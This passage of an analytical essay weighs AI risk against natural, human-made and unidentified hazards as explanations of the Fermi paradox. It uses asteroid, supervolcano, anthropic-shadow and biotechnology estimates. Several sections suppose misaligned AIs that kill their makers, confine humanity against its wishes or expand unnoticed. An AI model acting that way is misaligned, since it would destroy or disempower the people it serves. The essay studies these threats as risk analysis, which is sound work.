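*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes a falling birth rate as the filter. In Dougan's model, the average number of children per woman settles at about 1.35, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. The model's human population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falls below 10,000 around the year 3000. Dougan expects other intelligent species to decline in the same way once they have medicine, contraception and comfortable lives.

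Machines could replace the missing workers and explore space, so Dougan has to explain why we don't see them. Dougan answers that machines never become conscious and remain tools, which stop when nobody is left to use them.

Dougan gives little argument for this except that we see no machines colonising the galaxy, which is evidence about machines only if civilisations are common. A machine also doesn't need to be conscious to spread. Bacteria spread without being conscious, and a probe built to copy itself would keep following its instructions after its builders had died.

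The decline is also slow. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev guesses that we are 50 to 200 years from machines that can extend an industrial system in space without help from Earth. In Dougan's model there would still be at least a billion people then, and the world had only 1.6 billion in 1900. The explanation would fail if even one civilisation launched self-copying probes during its decline.

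### AI that sees no point in expanding

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilisations become too complicated for their members to run, so they hand the big decisions to AI. He thinks a truly rational AI would reject human motives for space travel such as romance, according to Universe Today, and prestige, according to Ivliev. If these are the main reasons to settle the galaxy, civilisations run by such AIs would not settle it, even if the AIs never harmed their makers.

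Ivliev agrees that an AI might have no interest in building an empire, but thinks it would still want backups. Let p be the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation confined to one place, V the value the civilisation puts on its long-term survival, and c the cost of sending backups elsewhere, as a share of its energy budget. If V is on the same scale as c, backups are worthwhile when

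p × V > c.

Sending probes to other stars could take very few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. At one launch a year, it would take 10,000 years to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years.

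The rule assumes that backups work and create no new dangers, but an AI might worry that distant copies would become rivals. It also doesn't apply to an AI that places no value on the future beyond some deadline, because V is then zero. Even so, Popov's argument holds only if nearly every AI rejects expansion, so a few exceptions are enough for Ivliev's. Fear alone could lead an AI to expand. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) argues that a civilisation worried about hostile neighbours would want to explore the galaxy thoroughly, and that self-copying probes would be the most efficient way to do it.

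### Expansion too quiet to notice

Perhaps AIs do expand and we have missed them. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) ran the Drake equation many times with varying inputs, and in most runs AI became widespread in the Milky Way. The paper suggests that such an AI would see unrelated biological life as neither a threat nor a resource, and would either ignore or study it.

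Small probes could escape our attention. Ellery thinks traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes, and suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which a visiting machine's nuclear reactors might have left behind. Hardly anyone has looked for such signs.

But every old machine civilisation would have to stay quiet for billions of years, because we could detect one that started rebuilding stars. For this reason, even Ivliev, who expects expansion to be quiet, doesn't think quietness explains the silence. He concludes that no old expanding civilisation has reached our solar system, and that the filter probably comes before a civilisation has self-sustaining industry in space. AI disasters of the kind Garrett describes are one possible cause, but Ivliev's argument would work equally well with others.

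### Which of these would be dangerous for us

An AI that kills everyone while pursuing a five-year goal is as bad for humanity as a paperclip maximiser. The difference matters only to other civilisations, because the maximiser would go on to consume their stars. AIs with limited or unstable goals therefore count fully as part of the risk from misaligned AI. A nuclear war that AI helped to start is also an AI risk, although keeping AI away from nuclear weapons might do more to prevent it than research on the goals of a superintelligence.

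In Dougan's scenario, extinction does not involve AI turning against anyone. Popov's AI leaves people alive, but if it kept them on one planet forever against their wishes, that could count as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Quiet expansion is compatible with AIs that kill their makers and with AIs that serve them. If it is common, we can learn very little about either kind of AI from the empty sky.

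Suppose d is the chance that a civilisation's own AI destroys it, and s is the share of those AIs that never visibly expand. The empty sky limits only the chance of a visible AI disaster, which is

d × (1 − s).

With 100 million civilisations in view, this can hardly be more than a few in 100 million. Even if 99% of deadly AIs did not spread, d could be no more than a few in a million. A large d would require s to be almost exactly 1, and none of the mechanisms above gives a good reason to expect that. If ours is the only civilisation in view, though, our observations set no limit on d.

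AI could also be a small part of the filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that there may be no single great obstacle, just poor odds of surviving many dangers. If AI silently destroyed nine civilisations in ten, it would account for only one of the roughly 22 factors of ten we need to explain, but we would still face a 90% chance of dying from it.

Someone who is sure that a deadly late filter exists can't dismiss AI so easily either. Suppose the prior chance that AI silently destroys nearly every civilisation was 1 in 1,000, and the chance that some unidentified hazard does was the same. If these are the only two candidates, learning that there is such a filter raises both to 50%. Like AI, the unidentified hazard would have to strike almost everywhere and leave no survivors who expand. It is easier to believe in one respect, because it need not involve a machine capable of crossing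 space. But we have more reason to think that every technical civilisation would build AI than that they would all run into a danger nobody can describe.

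## How large the natural hazards are

Natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars could kill people all over the world. Of the threats compared with AI, they are the easiest to measure, because geologists and astronomers can estimate how often each one strikes. Researchers can also put an upper limit on the total risk from natural hazards, including any that nobody has noticed.

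### The survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how dangerous nature could be, given that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. Suppose natural causes have the same chance, m, of wiping us out in any given year. The probability that we would have lasted this long is then

(1 − m)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If m, the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, were 1 in 1,000, our ancestors' chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 10⁸⁷, so we can rule that out. The upper limit on m depends on how small a chance of survival we are willing to accept. If we assume the chance was at least one in a million, m must be below about 1 in 14,000, and if we assume it was at least 10%, m must be below about 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%.

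The limits get tighter if we count from an earlier date.

| Starting point | Years survived | Highest yearly risk, allowing one in a million luck | Highest yearly risk, allowing one in ten luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Slightly more primitive fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
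| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The last row is less secure than it looks because it gives an upper limit on the risk to the whole genus *Homo*. Several species in the genus died out during those 2 million years, so the risk to any one species could be higher.

A 10% limit also doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true risk is lower. That chance depends on what you believed beforehand, and someone who started out almost certain that nature was very dangerous could still think so.

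The method covers even hazards that nobody has described, provided they are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. An unidentified danger large enough to compete with AI would therefore almost certainly have to be new. The survival record can't limit the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which our ancestors never faced. A natural disease that spreads by air travel combines an old hazard with a new condition. For it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest limit.

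Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against the fossil record. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives, have a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

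These estimates fit comfortably within the limits implied by humanity's 200,000 years of survival, except for the highest mammal estimate, which is slightly above the strictest limit in the table. Humans are probably safer than a typical mammal, since we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Our ancestors also probably drove some other hominins to extinction, in which case those species' short survival times overstate the natural risk.

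### Disasters that kill many and disasters that kill everyone

Extinction takes much more than a very high death toll. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

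Most asteroid impacts fall far short of this. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of 5 million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. That rate implies about 9 impacts per 100,000 years from the roughly 22,800 real near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide. Three hits is a small sample, and two other recent estimates are about half as high. At this rate, about 18 such asteroids should have struck since our species appeared, and we survived them all. An impact of this size could devastate a region, but asteroids under about 300 metres wide are probably too small to have global effects.

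The table compares this rate with estimates for other disasters that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected in 2019. A flood basalt is a series of eruptions that buries a huge area in lava. A supernova is an exploding star, and a gamma-ray burst is an extremely powerful flash of radiation from a cosmic explosion.

| Event | Average gap | Chance per century | Expected number in 200,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
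| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000 years | 1 in 110 | 18 |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | 0.03 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³ | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 | 0.2 to 12 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 | 0.006 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 |
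| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.001 |

The natural events most likely to cause extinction if they occur are rare. If we add up the rates for asteroids over 5 km, flood basalts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and assume that each would kill everyone, the total risk is still only about 1 in 47,000 per century.

### Asteroids and comets

The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide. An impact that large can cause fires and acid rain and throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. The effects of a 1 km asteroid are less clear, and some researchers think it would not cause a global catastrophe.

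Asteroids are also unusual among natural hazards because we can look for the next one. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids over 1 km and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. These totals are uncertain because astronomers often have to infer size from brightness. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a population model, estimates only 830 in total, give or take 60. According to Nugent and colleagues, no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting us. If so, only the undiscovered 5% or so matter for now, and the chance of an impact over 1 km in the next century falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 90,000.

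The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. A US law required NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but by August 2025 it had found 11,373, and an estimated 14,000 remained. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on 29 June 2026, which should raise the known share from 40% to 70%, according to the Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*. In simulations of the survey, *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) found that the telescope would detect about 127,000 near-Earth objects, including 91% of those over 1 km.

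By the start of December 2026, astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids and 125 near-Earth comets, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026*. The agency's risk list contains 2,221 objects with a nonzero, though usually very small, chance of hitting the Earth.

We might be able to deflect an asteroid if we found it early enough. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a 151-metre moon of a larger asteroid, and shortened the moon's orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's Hera probe reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and photographed a stadium-sized crater. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no way to deflect the asteroids it hadn't yet found. The method would also be hard to scale up, because a 10 km asteroid of the same density has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos and the same collision would barely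 move it.

Comet impacts are harder to rule out. Some comets spend nearly all their time far from the Sun, where surveys can't detect them, and we would have much less warning of an impact. It is also possible, though unlikely, that telescopes have missed most of a population of large, dark objects.

### Supervolcanoes and exploding stars

Estimates of how often very large volcanic eruptions happen differ by a factor of about 65. If the highest estimate is right, humans have lived through around a dozen eruptions that each ejected more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, so it is unlikely that a typical one could kill us all.

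The worst eruption of the past 2 million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it reduced the human population to about 1,000 people, which would make it the closest a natural event has come to wiping us out. The evidence for this is weak. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and climate records from Africa, averaged over decades, show no severe volcanic winter. The populations of most other great apes did not collapse at the time. A short, terrible period followed by a quick recovery could still have gone undetected.

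Flood basalts are a more plausible cause of extinction. Geologists link several to mass extinctions, including the one about 250 million years ago that may have killed up to 96% of species. But they happen so rarely that they add little to the risk in any one century. The same is true of exploding stars, whose rate astronomers can check by watching other galaxies.

### Whether survivors can trust their own history

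If a disaster had killed all our ancestors, we wouldn't be here to find the evidence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we therefore underestimate how likely the worst disasters are.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humans only a 10% chance of survival. Of 2,000 inhabited planets, 1,000 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 100 of those and on all 1,000 planets without one. Only one in eleven of the 1,100 planets with survivors would have an eruption in its past. Survivors who estimated the chance from their own planet's geological record would get about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the eruption gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they think we should have no confidence in estimates based on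 history.

They expect the problem to be worst for hazards known mainly from traces on the Earth, such as supervolcanoes. Counting asteroids through a telescope largely avoids it, because the asteroids now in orbit are there whether or not earlier impacts killed anyone.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by assuming that early humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step happens by chance, their limits on the yearly extinction risk weaken by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because a very dangerous world would kill species that were slow to pass it. If the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 and science usually took a million years to develop, nearly all of the few species that developed it would have done so unusually fast. They would look back on about 1,000 years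 of history, rather than humanity's 200,000.

The limits fail only if science could hardly have appeared much sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

### Using the date of the Earth's formation

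Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, got around the problem for disasters that would permanently sterilise a planet. For most of these, we can check whether other planets and stars have survived. The planets from Mercury to Neptune are all still there after 4.6 billion years, as are many much older stars, so events that destroy planets or stars must be rare.

This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so we couldn't see it happen elsewhere before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, it would usually destroy a region before late planets could form there, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the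 Big Bang. If each region lasted only 1.1 billion years on average, at most one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once per billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that we can usually learn nothing from when a planet formed. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its next few billion years as one that formed early. This is a good objection for most disasters, but vacuum decay would also stop new planets from forming, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date mainly for that case. Their limit doesn't apply to human-made disasters, or to natural ones that would kill us but leave the planet habitable.

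### Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our survival does not bias estimates of the eruption rate. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors see fewer past eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

To see this, suppose people have survived 11 periods and find traces of exactly one eruption. They consider two hypotheses, equally likely at first: the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. As before, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

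At the higher rate, people had only a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods, compared with 39% at the lower rate, so their survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, a history with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. This second ratio is the anthropic shadow. Together, the two ratios favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses favours a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin by exactly the same odds.

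Thomas also imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies the Earth. The Martian could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so it can clearly count humanity's survival as evidence. A human who knows the same facts about the Earth differs only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about the rate of eruptions. By the same reasoning, Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their limits. The vacuum decay limit would also get stronger, because the age of the universe could be taken at face value. That gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with the 2.5 billion that Tegmark and Bostrom got from the Earth's formation date.

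Not everyone has to accept this, because it depends on whether your own existence counts as evidence. Suppose there are many planets like ours, all with the same eruption rate. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a low rate becomes more probable because it leaves more survivors who could be you, so the odds are 72 to 1, as Thomas says. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a reference class of civilisations at our stage, there are survivors at either rate, so survival favours neither and leaves only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Thomas thinks we should be able to reason about chances in the ordinary way without first answering such questions.

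The best argument for a late filter relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, we should take the Earth's record of survival at face value, which makes it hard to use this argument to show that natural hazards are the larger danger.

### Why random disasters make poor filters

Even if natural disasters were much more common than they seem, they could hardly explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. Bostrom points out that asteroids and supervolcanoes strike at random, so some civilisations would escape by luck and could go on to colonise the universe.

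Suppose a civilisation needs 1,000 years to get from our stage to other stars. If the yearly extinction risk were 1 in 14,000, the highest rate consistent with the survival record, 93% of civilisations would make it. Even if they needed 10,000 years, about half would. A fatal disaster would have to strike every 27 years on average for only one in 10¹⁶ to survive 1,000 years.

At that rate, a species would have about a 1 in 10³²⁰⁰ chance of lasting 200,000 years, so no civilisations would reach our stage. A steady natural hazard severe enough to be a late filter would therefore be an even stronger early filter. To be only a late filter, a danger has to start, or get far worse, at about the time a species develops advanced technology.

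A late filter would also be a poor reason to raise our estimate of the risk from asteroids, since astronomers have already measured that risk well. The forum post *The Great Filter isn't magic either* argues that anyone who fears a late filter should worry most about risks whose probabilities we may have badly misjudged, such as those from biotechnology.

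## Unidentified and human-made hazards as the larger threat

Natural disasters are too rare to be much of a danger this century, and too random to stop nearly every civilisation. A threat worse than AI would therefore have to be something that technological species do to themselves, or a danger that nobody has yet described.

### What a late filter would have to be like

The EA Forum article on the Great Filter gives three conditions that any late filter must meet:

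- It stops almost every civilisation that reaches our stage.
- It leaves no traces that we would have seen by now. An expanding AI fails here.
- It is compatible with our being alive to ask about it. A collapse of space itself fails here, since it would have killed us too.

Most of the disasters people worry about cannot explain why we have met no other civilisations. They would be invisible from another star and come late enough for a species to reach our stage first, but too many civilisations would escape them. In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) made this argument about war and global warming. Warming might kill 100 million civilisations in every billion, or even 900 million, but Alexander saw no way for it to kill 999,999,999. Occasionally a civilisation would get into space before it ruined its planet, and we would have met it.

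Even a billion may be too small. If there have been 10¹⁶ civilisations like ours, a disaster that killed 90% of them would leave 10¹⁵ survivors, and we would still have to explain why we can't see any of them.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and physics experiments

Nuclear war falls far short of the roughly 99.99% risk that a filter needs. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* gives a hypothetical example in which the accepted estimate of the risk is 10%, one new paper lowers it to 5%, and another raises it to 20%. Oddly, the paper that lowers the estimate should make us more willing to believe that nuclear war is the filter, because it shows that earlier researchers missed important facts and that others may still be missing. The paper that raises the estimate leaves less room for a surprise.

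If the 20% applied to every century, about one civilisation in nine would survive 1,000 years. The proportion would take 16,500 years to fall to one in 10¹⁶, and by then the survivors would have had plenty of time to leave.

Species also differ in how peaceful and cooperative they are. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis's 2012 post, suggested that we had already been lucky in the Cold War, linking to an article about Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. The reply was that bad luck of this kind couldn't explain why everyone else was dead, including aliens who were better than us at cooperating. *Civilizational filters and the Fermi paradox*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, similarly argues that if wars with weapons of mass destruction are the main filter, peaceful civilisations will survive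 more often, and if the main filter is a danger that takes large-scale coordination to avoid, civilisations that coordinate well will. To be a late filter, such a danger would have to destroy even the most peaceful and cooperative species.

An engineered pandemic is harder to prevent through good government, because a small group or even one person might be able to start it. A species would need nearly everyone with the necessary skills to avoid misusing them for a very long time. But to end a civilization permanently, the disease would have to reach every refuge and isolated community, or leave the survivors unable ever to rebuild. Some species would presumably have settled a second planet first, or have bodies that are harder to infect.

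Physics experiments would better explain why we see no other civilisations. Another commenter on Lewis's post suggested that physics might be "booby trapped", meaning that every technological civilisation eventually runs an experiment that wrecks its planet in a way nobody can foresee. Even peaceful, well-governed species would run it. If the damage were confined to the planet, we would not see it from Earth.

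Cosmic rays hit planets and moons with more energy than any particle collider on Earth can reach, without destroying them, so the fatal experiment would have to create conditions that don't occur naturally. Every species would also have to run the experiment before it had a self-sufficient settlement somewhere else. If one species in a thousand settled a second planet first, the experiment would explain only three of the sixteen factors of ten.

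*Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes disasters of too much coordination, which needn't kill anyone. In these, a world government stops life from ever spreading visibly through space, either by banning the necessary technology or by forbidding its use for expansion. A government confined to one solar system might fear that colonists would escape its control and eventually eclipse it. The post contrasts this with disasters that happen partly because no world government has the power to prevent them. Reducing one risk may increase the other, since an institution strong enough to prevent nuclear war permanently might also be strong enough to confine us to this solar system. To work as a filter, though, too much coordination requires every civilisation to end up with such a government, and every one of those governments to last as long as its species without letting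 a single ship escape.

Explanations based on wars, plagues, accidents or governments share a weakness, because they require a huge number of unconnected species to fail separately. An explanation based on a single older civilisation policing the galaxy would avoid this problem. The commenter who proposed the booby trap also imagined that the first lasting civilisation hid outposts deep in the crust of every planet that destroy any species able and inclined to use up the galaxy.

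This doesn't support the distraction argument much. Anything that can watch every planet for millions of years has spread through space without our noticing, and it is probably a machine or relies heavily on machines. If machines can spread unnoticed, an apparently empty sky is poor evidence against AIs that expand.

### An unknown danger or a hidden rarity

None of the named hazards clearly passes the test, so some people point to one that is still unidentified. In *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, Shmi concluded that there was "a big unknown ahead" and that people should therefore stop quoting probabilities of doom.

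Commenters on Lewis's post had already discussed this in 2012. One inferred that an unidentified risk was more likely than AI, and another objected that this assumed a late filter. The next commenter agreed with the objection, didn't think a bigger threat would follow AI, and suspected, and "certainly" hoped, that some hidden factor makes civilisations rare.

The same writer also raised the possibility that most species like ours live inside the territory of an older species' AI, which lets them get as far as we have but doesn't let them colonise galaxies. The writer wasn't sure what our civilisation should do about that.

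Hidden rarity does seem the better guess. A commenter elsewhere in the thread argued that it would be much less surprising to learn that fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ evolves intelligent life than that fewer than one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ avoids destroying itself. Probabilities that small arise naturally when a long molecule has to assemble itself by chance. Wars and accidents are much less likely to produce them, because a different decision or a well-placed refuge can save a species.

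An unidentified late filter might also be harmless. The commenter who proposed the booby trap and the hidden outposts listed five possible filters, and only those two would clearly be deadly. In another, a civilisation finds somewhere more attractive than the stars before it can travel to them, perhaps by uploading itself into whatever the universe runs on.

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* suggests a general pressure towards extinction rather than any particular hazard. It argues that people who take a threat seriously are at a disadvantage at every level. The post's imaginary example is a threat from Cthulhu, the monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. A leader who spends money on defending against Cthulhu loses out to one who spends it on growth, armies or popular welfare programmes, and a researcher who works on the defence could produce more papers on something else.

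Pressure from rivals is a plausible reason why civilisations prepare too little for remote dangers. It is less plausible that this pressure affects every civilisation, since a species with a single long-lived government would have fewer rivals to worry about. The pressure also applies to every hazard that is costly to prevent, including AI. It would be a reason to raise our estimates of many risks, but not to rank an unidentified risk above the others.

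We can use Shulman's numbers to put a rough limit on how much the lack of visible alien civilisations should add to our estimate of the risk from unidentified hazards. They give a 6.25% chance that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves, or about 15% with some weight on the self-indication assumption (SIA). If we attribute all of this to hazards that nobody has described, the risk from them is serious. It should rank above AI for someone who puts the danger from AI at 2%, but not for someone who puts it at 20%.

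### Putting a probability on a danger nobody can name

People can also try to estimate unknown dangers without astronomical evidence. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have drawn many balls and none has been black, but we keep drawing, and we can't put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one at home from common materials, our civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

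To get a number out of the urn, assume that every draw has the same unknown chance of being black, and that at the start we thought every value of that chance equally likely. After n safe draws, the probability of at least one black ball in the next m draws is

m / (n + m + 1).

If we count 1,000 important inventions so far and expect another 100 this century, the answer is 9%. If we count only 20 technologies that transformed society and expect five more, it is 19%. If we count a million smaller inventions and expect 10,000 more, it is 1%. We can't determine from the urn picture which way of counting is right. This is the problem of the reference class, the group of past cases to which we compare a new one.

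The draws also differ from one another, so having survived the invention of the plough and the stirrup is very weak evidence that we would survive technologies that act on a whole planet at once. A black ball also isn't necessarily a late filter, because Bostrom's hypothesis concerns the devastation of civilisation, and the death of 15% of the world's population would count. He also thinks that much stronger policing and global government could protect a civilisation from black balls, so some species might draw one and survive.

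Another way to estimate the risk from unidentified hazards is to count the dangers already discovered. Sotos charts existential threats by the period in which they appeared and lists four human-made ones for the computer age: nuclear weapons, engineered plagues, climate change, and the possibility that society can no longer function without internet-connected systems. These four appeared in about 80 years. If that rate continued, about five more would appear in the next century. If each had a 1% chance of killing everyone, their combined risk would be about 5%.

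That calculation uses real cases, but the 1% is a guess. The list is also generous. Sotos admits that the internet threat is debatable, because the world managed well without a global internet in 1995. It seems reasonable to set aside several per cent for dangers we haven't thought of. But a late filter would have to destroy almost every civilization that reaches it, and we can't establish that one exists by counting past inventions or scares.

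### Sotos on biotechnology

Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks that fears about superintelligence "distract attention from the true loci of danger", by which he means above all the misuse of biotechnology by people.

He separates the intelligence that directs an attack, which he calls the central system, from the peripheral systems that do the damage, such as weapons, microbes and words. The smallpox virus has no intelligence, yet it helped destroy the Aztec civilisation. Stalin was not superintelligent, but through the Soviet security services he killed a million people in two years of peace, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

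A superintelligence would start with the peripheral systems that humans already have. Sotos therefore expects people to carry out any given attack before a superintelligence does. They would have help from what he calls savant software, which far exceeds humans in only one or a few areas. He argues that savant software for biology must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence by definition excels at biology and nearly everything else.

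He then puts numbers on the risk. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is (1 − P)ᴺʸ. Setting this to one half gives the median lifetime,

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so per year, civilisation's median lifetime is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of these biologists shortens it by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 such biologists, adding the superintelligence shortens the median lifetime by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra biologist.

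These results all depend on giving the superintelligence the same P as a person. Sotos also considers a much more hostile one. He starts from a 2008 survey in which researchers gave a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people by 2100, and generously raises this to 5% a year. At that rate, the superintelligence is as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. He doesn't calculate the effect on the median lifetime, but by his formula, adding this superintelligence to 3,000 biologists cuts it from 231 years to about 13.

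The table repeats the calculation for two larger values of N. The largest, 180,000, is roughly the number of people who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos uses this group as a stand-in for people with sophisticated knowledge of the subject.

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime | Loss from one more such person | Median lifetime with the hostile superintelligence | Its share of the yearly risk |
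| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | 11 minutes | 3 years | 22% |

With the number of biologists in Sotos's main example, the superintelligence accounts for nearly all the danger. Even the original survey figure, spread over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, would cut the median lifetime by 36 years, from 231 to 195, rather than by 28 days.

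Sotos himself makes the same point about dangerous human actors. About 2,755 people and families had at least a billion dollars when he wrote. If each had a one in a million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% chance per year, it would be 4.2 years.

He argues that 50,000 people able to end civilisation is a more immediate and more probable prospect than a superintelligence that wants to kill us all. His conclusion therefore depends on his beliefs that N is very large and that hostile AI is unlikely, neither of which follows from the formula. Someone who believed that AI was more dangerous and that few people could end civilisation would get the opposite ranking from the same formula.

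Nobody knows N. People who have published on genetic techniques don't necessarily know how to cause a collapse, and Sotos calls this part of his essay speculative. If 180,000 people had each had a one in a million chance per year of causing a collapse since 2015, civilisation would have had only a 14% chance of lasting until now. Its survival is some evidence, though not very strong, that the true risk is lower.

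Sotos also argues that if people already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to the risk. This is true, but the same limit would apply to biologists if a superintelligence were 99% likely to kill us in that time. Sotos gives people priority because he expects their threat to come first.

A further difficulty with Sotos's advice is that better control of biotechnology would make a dangerous AI matter more. The loss caused by one more actor is roughly proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of people able to end civilisation, so it grows quickly as N falls. If governments reduced N from 3,000 to 30, the median lifetime of civilisation would rise to about 23,000 years, and one more actor of the same kind would shorten it by 745 years instead of 28 days. Sotos's partial reply is that controls on laboratories and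 weapons would also hinder an AI that needed them. He admits that a superintelligence might invent new means of attack, but thinks it would have no need to if we had left the old ones unguarded.

It is also unclear how many of these disasters would be existential. Sotos counts both extinction and the collapse of civilisation, by which he means a profound loss of technology, for example to a level where people could no longer communicate between stars. People might recover from such a collapse in a few thousand years.

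The number of dangerous people also bears on why we see no other civilisations. With 180,000 on every planet, only one civilisation in 10¹⁶ would get through 205 years without a collapse, which looks like a late filter. But if survivors can rebuild, each civilisation gets many more attempts. With 3,000 dangerous people on every planet, 5% of civilisations would get through 1,000 years at the first attempt.

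### Whether AI makes more people dangerous

Sotos expected software to increase N by giving ordinary people the knowledge of experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best chatbots of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

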